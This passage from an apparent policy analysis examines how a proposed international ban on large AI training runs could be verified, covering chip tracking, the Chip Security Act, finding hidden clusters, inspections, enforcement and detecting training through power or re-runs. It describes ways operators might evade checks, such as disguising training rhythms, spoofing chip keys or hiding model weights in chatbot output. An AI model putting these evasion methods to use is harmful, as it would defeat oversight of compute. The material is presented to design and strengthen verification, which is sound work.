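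At the 2025 price of roughly $31,000 per H100, $1 billion would buy about 32,000 of them, though the true number depends on the chip models and the smugglers' markup. Those 32,000 would be about 0.2% of the more than 15 million H100-equivalents in the world in January 2026, which fits Nvidia's description fairly well. Yet at half their top speed, they could reach MIRI's limit of 10^24 FLOP in less than nine hours.

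An export control can succeed even if some chips get through. If smugglers supply 5% of the chips China would otherwise have bought, the control has still slowed China down. Tracking for a worldwide ban on large training runs would have to miss far fewer chips, because one secret cluster of a few thousand is enough to break the ban.

Today's smuggling is an imperfect guide to what would happen under a treaty. Chips are smuggled into China partly because Chinese buyers want them and the Chinese government has no reason to help Washington stop the trade. Under MIRI's agreement, China would be a founding member with its own inspectors and its own reasons to worry about other members cheating, so smugglers would lose their largest safe market. But a ban would also make unregistered chips much more valuable to anyone still determined to build a forbidden model, and some of those people might work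 for governments.

Paper records seem to track chips well up to the first buyer but poorly after that. They also help investigators reconstruct what happened once they have a suspect. To notice a missing chip before there is a suspect, someone has to check for it in person or rely on a signal from it.

### Checking location by signal delay

The most discussed technical method uses the time a signal takes to travel to estimate a chip's location. Satellite navigation would work poorly because its signals are easy to fake and too weak to get through the walls of a data centre.

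A trusted computer at a known place, called a landmark server, sends the chip a message over the internet. Modern Nvidia chips can prove their identity with a secret cryptographic key, and James Petrie of the Future of Life Institute told Transformer that Nvidia's documentation shows the necessary key is already in the processors. The chip signs the message with the key and sends it back. The server checks the signature and measures how long the exchange took. If each message contains a new random number, the owner can't reuse an old reply.

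A signal in optical fibre covers about 200 km per millisecond. If the reply arrives after 10 milliseconds, the signal spent at most 5 milliseconds travelling in each direction, so the chip can be at most 1,000 km away:

maximum distance = 200 km per millisecond × round-trip time ÷ 2

The chip may be much closer than this limit, because internet cables rarely run in a straight line, network equipment adds delays, and the chip needs time to compute its signature. Every extra millisecond adds 100 km to the limit. These delays make the chip look farther away than it is, so they don't help a smuggler, who would want it to look closer. If he left a relay in Malaysia that forwarded messages to a chip in China, the extra distance would delay the reply. Radio links could make the chip look closer, because radio waves travel through air at nearly 300 km per millisecond, faster than signals in cables.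 A cautious inspector would therefore treat a 10-millisecond reply as proof only that the chip is within 1,500 km.

How useful this is depends on geography. Mainland China is well over 1,500 km from southern Malaysia, so if a chip replied to a server in southern Malaysia within 10 milliseconds, that could rule out a move to the mainland. Hanoi is only about 140 km from the Chinese border, so a server there would need a reply within about 1.4 milliseconds, leaving almost no time for detours or computation. Using several servers in different directions can narrow the area, since the chip has to be within range of all of them.

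Researchers have demonstrated the method on H100s, using servers on Google's ordinary cloud service as landmarks. This is good evidence that current chips can support the method without new hardware, but weaker evidence that it would work against determined cheats, who could keep a chip offline, block the software or try to extract the key. With the key, they could have another device impersonate the chip at the approved address while the real one ran elsewhere. A chip that doesn't respond might be stolen, broken or merely switched off, so someone would still have to check in person.

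The cost appears modest. Research from IAPS suggests that Nvidia could roll out the necessary software update for less than $1 million. IAPS estimates that global coverage would take 100 to 500 landmark servers at about $25,000 a year each, or $2.5 million to $12.5 million a year. Using existing cloud servers might reduce that cost. IAPS thinks the system could be ready in as little as six months, while some critics say it would take two to three years, the usual time for major changes to a chip's design. The critics' estimate matters less if the key is already on the chips. In September 2026, Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology also found that signal checks were the cheapest of the main options, according to Infobae.

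In March 2026 the Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, called the proposed tracking requirements untested and potentially infeasible. But Bill Foster, a Democratic congressman who supports the requirements, says Nvidia's representatives told him privately that the company could certainly comply. Nvidia has not confirmed this or put it in writing.

Nvidia's tracking tool supports Foster's account. In December 2025 the company introduced Fleet Intelligence, which lets customers monitor their chips and can show what country the chips are in. On 30 November 2026 Nvidia announced that some overseas cloud companies would have to use the tool so that the Commerce Department could audit them, and that Nvidia would visit customers' sites after delivery. CBS News' *Nvidia expands chip export controls and tracking as Jensen Huang faces lawmakers* reports that the tool covers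 more than 100,000 data-centre chips. Even if each chip were equivalent to three H100s, together they would make up about 2% of the world's capacity at the start of the year.

Signal delay is more useful for export control than for MIRI's agreement, because export officials mainly want to know whether a chip is in China. Inspectors looking for secret clusters need to know whether a chip is in the declared facility or in a warehouse across the road. Delays can't separate two locations that close together, so someone has to check the serial numbers in the racks.

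### The Chip Security Act

The Chip Security Act is the closest thing to a chip register in American legislation. Bill Huizenga, a Republican, introduced it in the House on 15 May 2025 with Foster and six others, and Senator Tom Cotton introduced a companion bill. The original text gave the Commerce Department 180 days to require location verification on advanced AI chips before export, according to Congress.wiki.

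Congress has since softened it. Huizenga's longer version of 28 June 2026, in the House Rules Committee's *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33* (2026), would require a "chip security mechanism" for AI chips that companies export, re-export or transfer within a foreign country. The mechanism would have to reliably show whether anyone has diverted the chips to a destination of concern. These destinations are countries under an American arms embargo, such as China, and any others that the Commerce Department names.

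The exporter could also comply without a signal from the chip, by arranging regular inspections or inventories at the customer's site. An American company that keeps continuous control of its chips abroad, as a cloud company might, could periodically certify that it still has them all. The department could accept other methods and set stricter rules for riskier countries or customers.

The timetable is also longer. The department would study the options and report to Congress within 210 days, propose rules within 270 days and issue final rules within a year. It would then reassess the methods each year for several years and could require better ones. If a check fails to confirm that a chip is where it should be, the final rules could require companies to tell BIS after a reasonable time for repairs.

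The department would also gain the power, but not the duty, to keep a record of exported AI chips, in effect a register, with the location and current user of each. It could demand the necessary information from anyone involved in designing, making, selling, guarding or shipping the chips.

The Act would not oblige the department to require physical changes to chips, or anything that hinders how they work, such as the kill switches that critics fear. The rules would not apply to companies that only manufacture chips to other firms' designs, such as TSMC, whereas MIRI's monitoring starts in TSMC's factories. They would also exclude gaming cards and other products not meant for data centres, as well as ordinary central processors and network switches. The department could waive the requirements if they placed an undue burden on American competitiveness and foreign chips were already undermining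 the controls, but it would have to notify Congress 30 days in advance.

The Act's most important limit for a shutdown is that it covers only exports, so its requirements would not apply to chips in the United States. The record could include a Malaysian company's 500 Nvidia chips but none of the chips in Colossus 2 in Tennessee. It would also omit Huawei's site in Inner Mongolia, because Huawei's chips aren't American exports. A government would need a separate law to enforce a compute cap at home.

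The Congressional Budget Office expects the Bureau of Industry and Security to need the equivalent of only ten more full-time employees, at a cost of $12 million through 2031. Ten people could write rules and process applications, but they could not visit thousands of data centres, so the companies would have to do most of the checking.

Industry groups oppose mandatory tracking mainly because they think foreign customers will buy Chinese chips instead. That risk was limited in 2025, when Huawei was far behind in quality and output, but it would grow as Chinese chips improved. Each lost sale would also weaken the register by replacing a chip that Washington could track with one that it could not.

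The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved a revised bill on 26 March 2026. Bloomberg Government reported a voice vote, but FastDemocracy's *Chip Security Act* lists a recorded vote of 42 to 0 and no later vote by the full House. The bill's supporters turned to the National Defense Authorization Act, a defence law that Congress has passed every year for decades.

In July 2026 *Tech* (2026), a news item on Senator Jim Banks' website, reported that a package of changes to the Senate's defence bill would include the Act. By November the Senate's version contained it, according to The Korea Times' *US lawmakers push for tougher China export controls in defense bill* (2026), though the Trump administration had not endorsed it. On 3 December Senate Banking Committee chair Tim Scott, the last lawmaker whose consent was needed, agreed to include the Act in the final bill, as Eastland reported in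 *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales*.

That report relies on unnamed people who described the changes to the Chip Security Act as minimal. The Act was likely to become law, but as of 4 December, congressional leaders had not released the final text and neither chamber had voted on it.

Foster plans to propose in 2027 that owners need a licence to operate advanced AI chips, and that each chip check its licence before connecting. This could stop someone from using a diverted chip, whereas the Chip Security Act would only help officials find it.

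## How would undeclared clusters be found and dealt with?

Sales records can show that a thousand chips are missing, but someone still has to find them. How hard they are to find depends mostly on how many are in one place. A site with 100,000 chips is difficult to hide from a satellite, but sixteen chips would fit in a cupboard.

### Searching from above

Epoch AI's *Methodology* explains how its researchers find data centres. They start with news reports, company announcements and social media posts, then look at satellite images of the area for three features that warehouses and factories rarely have together: large cooling units with fans, a row of backup generators, and an electrical substation. They knew only that Amazon was building somewhere in Madison County, Mississippi, and found the site by spotting freshly cleared land and comparing the buildings on it with an Amazon data centre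 in Indiana.

The cooling equipment also indicates a cluster's rough size, because nearly all the electricity that chips use turns into heat. At a Google building in Omaha, the researchers counted seven cooling towers with two fans each, measured the fans, and calculated a cooling capacity of 210.5 megawatts. A permit gave almost exactly the same figure. In other checks, their estimates were between 77% and 118% of the reference value. They have also made larger mistakes. At a Microsoft site in Wisconsin, they at first calculated an impossible 1.5 gigawatts because they had misidentified the type of cooling. Amazon's standard buildings have no obvious fans outside, though a single building can hold tens of thousands of chips.

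When Epoch AI launched its database in November 2025, the 13 American sites in it held about 15% of the world's AI computing capacity. A year later, the sites in the database held 45%, with a 90% confidence interval of 30% to 78%. But most of them are in the United States, where many local governments publish permits online, and their owners weren't trying to hide them. Huawei wasn't hiding its site in Inner Mongolia either, and Epoch AI estimated it at 170 megawatts partly from the company's own disclosures. The database is therefore good evidence that outsiders can find ordinary commercial data centres, but much weaker evidence that they could find a secret one.

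Infrared images can show whether a site is running. Scher and Thiergart (2025), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, note that a working data centre may stay at nearly the same temperature all day because its chips run continuously. SatVu (2025), a company that sells thermal images from space, published an image of a site in Rockdale, Texas, sharp enough to show activity in the cooling systems and substations. That site belongs to a bitcoin-mining company, and inspectors would have to go inside such a building to tell whether the heat came from mining computers or AI chips.

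### Where satellites stop working

*How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) describes how clusters get harder to detect as they shrink. A site with 10,000 H100-equivalents draws about 10 megawatts. It needs only about 2,000 square metres of floor but has cooling equipment normally found on much larger buildings, so it looks odd from above. A site with 1,000 can use the same kind of chillers as a hospital or supermarket. A cluster of 100 fits in a 12-metre shipping container with ordinary air-conditioning units.

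Koopmanschap and Barten's main evidence for a limit near 10,000 is a computer program that identifies data centres in satellite images. In its test, the program found every data centre above 10 megawatts and missed all four smaller ones. Four is a very small sample, and Koopmanschap and Barten acknowledge that their figure rests on this single analysis. Scher and colleagues also think intelligence services could probably find sites of around 10,000, but those services don't publish what they can detect.

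Electricity records become less useful at about the same size. AI chips draw a steady load day and night, unlike most offices and shops. Koopmanschap and Barten cite an estimate of 335 to 1,325 data centres worldwide above 10 megawatts. Inspectors could work through a list of those sites, even with bitcoin mines and other heavy users added. Scher and colleagues suggest visiting every aluminium smelter to make sure nobody has turned it into a data centre. But a cluster of 100 H100-equivalents uses about 100 kilowatts, which is normal for a medium-sized business, and there are millions of those. A site that generated its own power might not appear in a utility's records.

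These limits assume that nobody is hiding the cluster. If a government is, Koopmanschap and Barten think that even sites of 10,000 to 100,000 H100-equivalents can't be ruled out. They try to estimate the most chips that could be hidden by counting those whose owners are unknown. Of 20.2 million AI chips in Epoch AI's records, researchers have traced 15.7 million to the company that owns them, and could probably trace much of the rest, leaving perhaps a million unaccounted for. But knowing who owns a chip doesn't reveal where it is, so a government could hide more than that by quietly taking chips from a company whose purchases are all on record.

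Teague, Rajmohan and Muehlhaeuser (2026), in *Could Underwater Data Centers Pose a Risk to AI Treaty Verification?*, think a cheat would be more likely to build a cluster underground or inside a disguised factory than on the seabed. Powering and cooling 100,000 H100-equivalents underwater would be manageable, but repairs would be much harder. When Meta trained its Llama 3 model on 16,384 H100s, faults interrupted the run about every three hours. Technicians often fix the connections in such clusters by unplugging a part and plugging it back in, which nobody can do inside a sealed underwater capsule. A rich state could install many spares and accept delays. Infrared satellites would probably miss a running cluster because the sea would disperse its heat so well. Inspectors would have a better chance of finding it during construction, because only about 20 to 30 ships in the world can lay the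 necessary power cables, and commercial ships carry tracking transponders.

Smaller clusters are harder to find, but they also take longer to train a model. Under the assumptions used earlier for H100s, a training run the size of Grok 4's would take about two months on 100,000 chips, about 19 months on 10,000 chips, and nearly 16 years on 1,000 chips. Inspectors would therefore have much longer to find a 1,000-chip cluster before it finished such a run, unless better training methods reduced the computation needed.

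### Finding the small clusters

Appendix D of MIRI's draft rates eleven methods of finding chips, once for a government searching its own territory and once for foreigners checking that it searched honestly, because the two have different powers. The table below combines the ratings. The first mark in each cell is for the domestic search and the second is for the international check: ● means very useful, ○ somewhat useful but unreliable, and – not listed as useful. The columns give the cluster's size in H100-equivalents.

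| | 100,000 | 10,000 | 1,000 | 100 | 16 | 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| When authorities would register such clusters | Day 1 | Day 1 | Day 10 | Day 100 | Year 2 | Never |
| Mandatory reporting by owners | ● ● | ● ● | ● ● | ● ● | ● ● | – – |
| Sales and supply records | ● ● | ● ● | ● ● | ○ ● | ○ ● | – – |
| Inspections | ● ● | ● ● | ● ● | ● ● | ○ ○ | – – |
| Storage and payment offers | – ○ | – ○ | ○ ○ | ● ○ | ● ○ | – – |
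| Satellite and aerial images | ● ● | ● ● | ○ ○ | – – | – – | – – |
| Electricity monitoring | ○ ● | ○ ● | – – | – – | – – | – – |
| Human sources and interviews | ● ○ | ● ○ | ● ○ | ● ○ | ○ ○ | – – |
| Tracking software on the chip | – – | – – | – – | ○ ○ | ○ ○ | – – |
| Sting operations | – – | – – | – – | ● – | ● – | – – |
| Black-market monitoring | – – | – ● | ○ ● | ● ● | ● ● | – – |
| Whistleblowers | ○ ● | ○ ● | ○ ● | ○ ● | ○ ● | – – |

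These ratings are informed guesses, and some look generous. Mandatory reporting gets the highest rating for international checks at every size above one chip, yet a government running a secret project would leave it out of the report. The other methods are meant to catch what owners and governments don't declare.

Officials would start by comparing the declarations with several years of sales records from chip designers and server makers. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker et al., 2025) suggests also asking suppliers of other specialised parts, because a hidden data centre needs more than chips. Investigators would also interview people who build and maintain data centres, including air-conditioning technicians. Governments could offer to buy chips, or subsidise electricity for owners who moved their chips to a monitored site. They might also pay a little for broken chips,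 so that nobody repaired them for secret use.

To find chips that owners are deliberately hiding, Scher and colleagues propose undercover work, in which police pose as buyers or sellers to catch people dealing in unregistered chips. Countries would run these stings mainly at home, since running them abroad would likely cause a diplomatic dispute. Governments would also watch smuggling networks and repair shops. Scher and colleagues estimate that smugglers had brought between 100,000 and one million H100s into China by late 2025. Even 100,000 would be enough for a very large secret cluster if they were gathered in one place.

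Whistleblowers could help expose clusters of any size, though a small site has fewer people who might report it. Article X would protect employees, contractors, suppliers and officials who reported a violation in good faith, along with their families. It would void any confidentiality agreement that prevented reporting and offer them asylum abroad. Scher and colleagues considered paying informants but worried that governments would see it as bribing their citizens to betray them.

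The ratings imply that finding smaller clusters would intrude more on privacy. Inspectors can start looking for a cluster of 10,000 chips with images of buildings. For a cluster of 100 or 16, images and electricity monitoring get no mark, so investigators have to rely on information about people: who bought chips, who repaired them, and who is willing to inform on a colleague. They would then have to search the premises, with a warrant where the law requires one. The most intrusive searches would find the fewest chips, because small clusters hold only a small share of the world's chips. Scher and colleagues expect governments to register most chips quickly but to take much longer to register most clusters.

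Raising the limit to 1,000 H100-equivalents would avoid many of those searches, because investigators could leave most laboratories and small companies alone. But 1,000 H100s could reach the banned 10^24 FLOP in about 12 days, compared with two years for 16.

### A deadline the draft would miss

The 120-day deadline in Article V applies to every covered cluster. Under Appendix D, however, governments are expected to register clusters above 100 H100-equivalents by day 100, but those between 16 and 100 only during the second year. If both are right, countries with many small clusters would be breaking the agreement from day 121, however hard they tried to comply. That would be a bad start for an agreement that depends on trust, because nobody could easily tell whether a late government was trying to comply or stalling.

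Scher and colleagues suggest in their notes that deadlines could vary by cluster size. Governments might declare clusters of more than 100,000 chips within ten days and those of more than 10,000 within another thirty. The 1963 treaty on nuclear tests offers a precedent, since it left underground tests legal because they were so hard to detect. However, staggered deadlines would give a dishonest government more time to break up a cluster and hide the pieces.

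### Challenge inspections

Suppose American analysts notice unusual cooling equipment on a factory in western China. Under Article XI of the draft, the United States could ask China for an explanation, and China would have 36 hours to acknowledge the question and five days to answer. The United States could also request a challenge inspection under Article X. If the Executive Council approved, China would have to let inspectors in within 24 hours. Until then, officials could watch the site and search people and vehicles leaving it. Both governments would have to agree on the members of the inspection team, who could report only information relevant to the agreement. No country would have to accept more than 20 challenge inspections a year.

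A day's notice is probably short enough for large clusters, since nobody could remove 10,000 chips from a watched building unnoticed. But if the watchers arrive late, a day is far too long for a cluster of sixteen chips, because its two servers would fit in a van.

The bigger weakness is that the Executive Council acts by consensus, so the United States or China could veto an inspection on its own soil. Blocking is much harder under the 1993 Chemical Weapons Convention, on which Scher and colleagues modelled the procedure, because an inspection goes ahead unless three quarters of that treaty's council members vote to stop it. Article X of their proposal bans deliberate concealment from satellites, so a disguised data centre would be a violation whatever its chips were doing, but proving the violation might still require an inspection.

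The precedents are stronger for routine inspections than for challenge inspections. Members of the Chemical Weapons Convention declared 97 production facilities, and inspectors have confirmed the destruction of most of them. But no member used its right to demand a challenge inspection in the convention's first twenty-five years. American and Russian teams carried out hundreds of inspections in the first few years after START I took effect in 1994, which shows that rivals can get used to foreign inspectors at their missile bases, although each side had agreed to those visits in advance.

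Cases involving undeclared sites are less encouraging, because inspectors can expose a violation but need other governments to stop it. Intelligence from member states helped the International Atomic Energy Agency uncover secret enrichment in Iran, and led it to demand a special inspection over undeclared plutonium in North Korea. North Korea later left the Non-Proliferation Treaty and built nuclear weapons.

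### What would follow a violation

The Executive Council could order closer monitoring, make the violator give up chips, call for sanctions, or recommend what the draft calls Protective Actions. Requiring consensus is a problem here too, because neither the United States nor China is likely to vote to punish itself.

The draft gets around this by leaving much of the enforcement to individual governments. Each of the two founders would run its own verification effort through its intelligence agencies and would receive everything the technical body learned. If a government had credible evidence that somebody was working towards superintelligence, Article XII would let it act against a member of the agreement or a country that had never signed it, without waiting for the Council, which would review the action afterwards.

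Except in an emergency, a government would first have to try measures such as trade restrictions, frozen assets, visa bans or an appeal to the UN Security Council. After that it could sabotage the project with a cyberattack, seize the chips, or destroy them by military force. The draft says any attack must be necessary and proportionate, and forbids using it to take territory or overthrow a government. The attacker would have to explain publicly what it was targeting and what would make it stop. Members would promise not to retaliate against an attack that met these conditions. A country outside the agreement would not have made that promise, and might well treat the attack as the start of a war.

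Scher and colleagues justify this by the right of self-defence in Article 51 of the UN Charter. This stretches the article, which refers to cases where "an armed attack occurs", and lawyers have long disputed how early a state may strike. Their historical examples show that states strike early regardless. The United States and Israel reportedly used the Stuxnet computer program to wreck Iranian centrifuges in 2010, and both bombed Iran's nuclear sites in June 2025. American and British aircraft bombed Iraq in 1998 after it obstructed UN weapons inspectors.

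### Would the threat of force cause a war?

In his article, Yudkowsky goes further than Article XII. He asks governments to fear a war between nations less than a breach of the ban, and says allied nuclear powers should accept some risk of nuclear exchange to prevent large training runs.

Critics reply that such threats would not work against a nuclear power. If China told the United States to close its AI laboratories or see its data centres bombed, Washington would almost certainly refuse, because giving in would invite another ultimatum. It might also speed up its AI research and move the data centres somewhere harder to hit. China would then have to back down or start a war, so the threat would raise the risk of nuclear war without making AI any safer. Mistaken intelligence could be just as dangerous. Governments went to war in Iraq in 2003 over weapons that did not exist, and a hidden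 data centre is harder to confirm than a missile.

Yudkowsky's defenders say he was only describing how states would enforce a treaty, as they sometimes enforce others. Part of the disagreement is about how likely catastrophe is. Someone who believes that uncontrolled AI development will almost certainly kill everyone can accept a considerable risk of war to stop it, but someone who puts the chance at 5% has to ask whether the threat would add more danger than it removed.

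MIRI's main answer is that a coalition controlling the chip supply would rarely need to bomb anyone. It could refuse to sell chips and chipmaking machines to countries outside the agreement, and stop them from using rented chips for forbidden work. The chips they already had would gradually wear out or become obsolete. The coalition could also ban imports of their AI services, while offering members supervised access to its own clusters. If a country still tried to build a dangerous system, the coalition could impose sanctions and then sabotage the project before considering an air strike.

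This is convincing for most countries, which have few advanced chips and no way to make more, but much less so for the United States and China. MIRI itself says the plan only works if countries with very many chips are inside the coalition, and China is building up its own chip industry. The historical examples support this distinction. Iraq and Iran had no nuclear weapons when other countries bombed them, whereas North Korea, which has them, has mostly faced sanctions.

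A founding member could also break the agreement using chips it already had. An export ban would come too late to stop a training run that needed only two months. The other side would then have to choose between sabotage, an attack on a nuclear power, and restarting its own clusters.

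## How could inspectors check what permitted chips are doing?

MIRI's draft agreement lets companies keep running existing models, so inspectors would have to make sure that nobody was also training a new one on the same machines. Operators would want inspectors to do this without seeing the models, which are trade secrets, or customers' messages.

Article VII of the draft would require operators of declared facilities to accept continuous on-site verification, using methods that the technical body would choose and update. The possible methods listed include power meters, resident inspectors and remote shutdown. Operators would have to switch off any chips that these methods couldn't verify, and inspectors would keep checking that those chips stay off.

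### How training differs from inference

To serve a chatbot, a company loads copies of the model onto many small groups of chips. Each group handles its own customers' requests and rarely exchanges data with the others. In training, all the groups update the same model. Each group processes different data and calculates a small adjustment to every weight, and then the groups must combine their adjustments before starting the next step.

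This takes a lot of communication. If a model has 100 billion weights and each adjustment takes two bytes, every group has 200 gigabytes to share after each step. A connection of 25 gigabits per second, the speed above which MIRI's draft treats linked machines as a single cluster, would need 64 seconds to carry that much. Inference needs far less. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues, 2026) assumes that a chip serving customers produces 2,000 tokens (fragments of words) per second and sends about 200 bytes for each. A server with eight such chips would use about a thousandth of the same connection.

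Training also produces a distinctive pattern of electricity use. Chips draw more power while they calculate than while they exchange results, so a training cluster's power draw rises and falls about once a second. Inference has no such steady rhythm, because requests arrive at random times and the work varies with them. Even a single chip behaves differently during training. After the forward pass through the model, which is all that inference requires, the chip works backwards through the model to calculate adjustments to the weights. This takes about twice as much arithmetic as the forward pass. The chip then updates the weights, which causes a brief dip in power.

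The draft allows training runs of up to 10^24 FLOP, so distinguishing training from inference isn't always enough. If a site were doing a permitted run, inspectors would also need to know how many chips it was using and for how long.

### Measuring power

A meter on a data centre's power cable intrudes very little, because it records how much electricity the site uses and how that changes, but nothing about the data. The inspectors would own the meter, so they wouldn't have to trust the operator's equipment.

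Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026), in *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power*, simulated such a meter. The main difficulty is that the rhythm of training drifts, because every chip has to wait for the slowest one, and an overheating chip or a congested cable can slow the whole run for hours. The researchers tracked the drifting rhythm with a technique from sonar and gravitational-wave astronomy, and needed only two readings a second. They also tried eight ways of disguising the training. The only one that worked was to vary the amount of work in each step so much that the rhythm broke up. In small experiments, this increased the computation needed for training by 93% to 267%. If the same increase applied to a run the size of Grok 4's on 100,000 H100s, the run would take roughly four to seven months instead of two.

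These detection results come from simulated data, and the simulation mostly assumes that no equipment between the chips and the meter smooths out the signal. The method detects a regular rhythm in the signal, so it would also flag software that has a similar rhythm but isn't training a model.

A sensor next to the chip picks up much more. *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance* (Gargiulo and Kulp, 2026) describes a test with a sensor clamped around the power cables of an Nvidia H200, a successor to the H100. It recorded the current 10 million times a second while the chip ran 17 language models and 25 other kinds of work. Software then learned from these recordings to recognise when the chip was training a model, largely by detecting the weight update.

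Rahman and Tajdari (2026), in *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry*, used nine readings that Nvidia chips already report, such as power, temperature and memory use, instead of a sensor. This adds almost no overhead, but the operator's own software collects the readings and could fake them, so the method needs chips that protect their readings from tampering.

In all three studies, the researchers looked for signs of training. In *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, Kimpson (2026) instead recorded the current drawn by an H200 during permitted work and flagged readings that looked different, so inspectors don't have to predict every way of disguising training. The software found all 188 training episodes that Kimpson had hidden among ordinary inference, typically within three seconds.

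| Test | Measurement | Hardware | Ordinary training | Hardest disguise in the test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kimpson and colleagues | Power supply of a whole site | Simulation | At least 96% detected | As little as 27% detected in five minutes, at least 87% over a day |
| Rahman and Tajdari | The chip's own readings | Nine kinds of chip, up to eight chips at once | 98% accuracy | 43% accuracy |
| Gargiulo and Kulp | Current into the chip | One H200 | 97% accuracy | 48–88% detected, or at least 98% with an extra test |
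| Kimpson | Current, compared with a recording of permitted work | One H200 | At least 99.9% detected | At least 99.9% detected |

Kimpson's figures are the best, but they depend on the operator not secretly training a model while inspectors are recording. If it does, the software can learn to accept training as normal and raise no alarm. In one test, one kind of disguised training went completely undetected when training made up about 5% of the recording used to set the alarm level. Inspectors would need to control the chips during the recording, which means being on site.

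False alarms would also be a problem in large clusters. Kimpson's software raised one in 8.8 hours of permitted work, which is easy to deal with on a single chip, but at that rate a cluster of 100,000 chips would produce about 11,000 an hour. Inspectors would have to ignore isolated alarms and respond only when many chips raised one together. That may work, since a large training run has to use many chips, but none of the tests on real hardware involved more than eight chips. A meter for the whole site would be easier to manage, because at the rate in the day-long simulation, a thousand sites would produce about one false alarm a day.

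### Limiting the connections between chips

Inspectors could also make large training runs impractical. Under Article VII, the technical body could limit how fast data moves between chips. The operator would keep fast links within each small group of chips that runs a copy of a model, but would have to use slow links between groups. Chatbots would work much as before, but a training step across the groups that normally takes about a second could take more than a minute.

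Limiting connections reveals nothing about customers' data. Inspectors can check cables by looking at them, so this method needs less new technology than most of the others. Koopmanschap and Barten compared eight proposals for controlling AI through its hardware, five of which included such limits.

Limiting the speed of connections between groups of chips would not stop training inside a group, though. Companies run very large models on Nvidia's 72-chip racks, which have fast links between all their chips. Even 72 H100s would pass MIRI's post-training limit of 10^23 FLOP in about 16 days, and newer chips would be faster. Developers are also finding ways to train with less communication, which could let them spread a training run over many sites. Scher and colleagues claim only that slow connections would block training with 2025 methods.

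The draft also lets the technical body restrict the speed of calculations or the precision of the numbers used in them. Weather forecasting often needs long, precise numbers, while AI training works well with short ones. A supercomputer that could only use long numbers would still run forecasts well but would train AI models much more slowly.

### Re-running a sample of the work

An operator could declare everything its chips did, including which models they ran, on what inputs and with what results. Inspectors would repeat randomly chosen parts of this work on chips they trusted and compare the results. This is more intrusive than a power meter, because repeating the work requires the model and the data.

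Much of the later research builds on a design from *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (Shavit, 2023). Software built into each chip would occasionally save a snapshot of the weights in its memory. Developers would keep enough information about each training run to prove later how they had arrived at those weights. If an inspector found a snapshot that didn't match any legal run, the developer would have to explain it. Shavit wanted governments to be highly confident that nobody was breaking the rules, without revealing developers' models and data or monitoring consumers' computers.

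Random checks can be very effective. Suppose inspectors re-run a fraction f of all the segments of declared work, and a violation is spread over n segments. Their chance of missing any one of those segments is 1 − f, and their chance of missing all of them is (1 − f)^n. Their chance of catching the violation is therefore:

1 − (1 − f)^n

If inspectors re-run 1% of the work, they have a 63% chance of catching a violation that covers 100 segments and a 95% chance if it covers 300.

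Inspectors could catch a large secret training run by re-running a small random sample of a cluster's work. Suppose the work is divided into segments, each one hour on a server with eight H100s, or about 2.9×10^19 FLOP at half speed. A secret run of 10^24 FLOP would fill almost 35,000 segments. For a 100,000-chip cluster, re-running 0.01% of the segments would keep ten H100s busy and catch the run 97% of the time.

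| Size of the secret run | Segments | Re-running 0.01% (10 H100s) | Re-running 0.1% (100 H100s) | Re-running 1% (1,000 H100s) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10^22 FLOP | 347 | 3% | 29% | 97% |
| 10^23 FLOP | 3,472 | 29% | 97% | More than 99.9% |
| 10^24 FLOP | 34,722 | 97% | More than 99.9% | More than 99.9% |

These figures assume that re-running a false segment always exposes it. In practice, chips round numbers as they add them, so the result depends slightly on the order of the additions. An honest re-run may therefore differ a little from the original, and inspectors who tolerate small differences make some cheating possible. Cankaya and colleagues estimate that the operator of a 200,000-chip cluster could exploit this tolerance to smuggle out a one-terabyte model in less than three days, hidden in ordinary chatbot answers. This worst case assumes that every chip is fully busy and the operator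 controls all the answers. Software that makes inference exactly repeatable would help prevent such cheating. DeepSeek released such software in April 2026, apparently with little loss of speed.

Sampling also can't catch work that is missing from the record. To find it, inspectors would have to compare the declared work with a measure of everything the chips did, such as their total energy use, as *Verifying International Agreements on AI* suggests. The comparison would have to be very precise. If it were off by 5% in a cluster of 100,000 H100s, the work of 5,000 chips could go unnoticed, and those chips could reach 10^24 FLOP in a little over two days.

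*Verifying International Agreements on AI* is fairly optimistic that states could eventually check each other's compliance, but it deals with projects that use thousands of chips for several months. It recommends external measurements mainly where a small amount of undeclared work would do little harm, whereas MIRI's limits leave much less room for error.

### Signed reports from the chip

Chips could also produce the record themselves. A feature called secure boot lets a chip start only if its basic software is an approved version. That software could log which code, data and model the chip used. It could then sign the log with a secret key, as in a location check, so that nobody could alter it unnoticed. A limited open-source version of such signed logs already exists.

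Having the chip log its own work is in principle the most precise method, because inspectors don't have to guess what the chip did from its power use. But the log is only as reliable as the chip's security. The operator has the chip in its own building and can spend months attacking it, and a rival government may not trust the company that designed it.

Chip security features have a poor record so far. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* describes how a graduate student with a laptop broke a certified Intel security component in 2020. Intel reported 55 vulnerabilities in its own and AMD's security features in 2024. Companies can fix some flaws with a software update, but a hardware flaw may mean replacing the chip. At $30,000 each, replacing four million H100s would cost around $120 billion. Nvidia was estimated to have shipped about that many data-centre chips in 2023.

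### Checking the work without reading it

Inspectors who re-run an operator's work could steal its model, so researchers have looked for ways for inspectors to check the work without seeing the model. One is confidential computing, a chip feature that processes encrypted data in a protected area. The operator and the inspectors first agree on a program. The operator then supplies its model and the inspectors supply their tests, both encrypted. The chip runs the program without revealing either side's data to the other and signs the result, which may be only "pass" or "fail".

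Nvidia, Google and Huawei have all built or announced versions of this. The UK AI Security Institute used it in a pilot with Anthropic and the nonprofit OpenMined to run confidential safety tests. The pilot shows that the idea works for individual tests between organisations that want to cooperate, but not that the protection would survive an attack by a government with physical access to the chips.

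Inspectors could also do the checking in a separate building. They would supply and guard the computers, while the operator would guard the outside and control everything that left, including radio signals and any storage devices people carried. Neither side would have to trust the other's chips, but someone would have to build these sites and run them for years.

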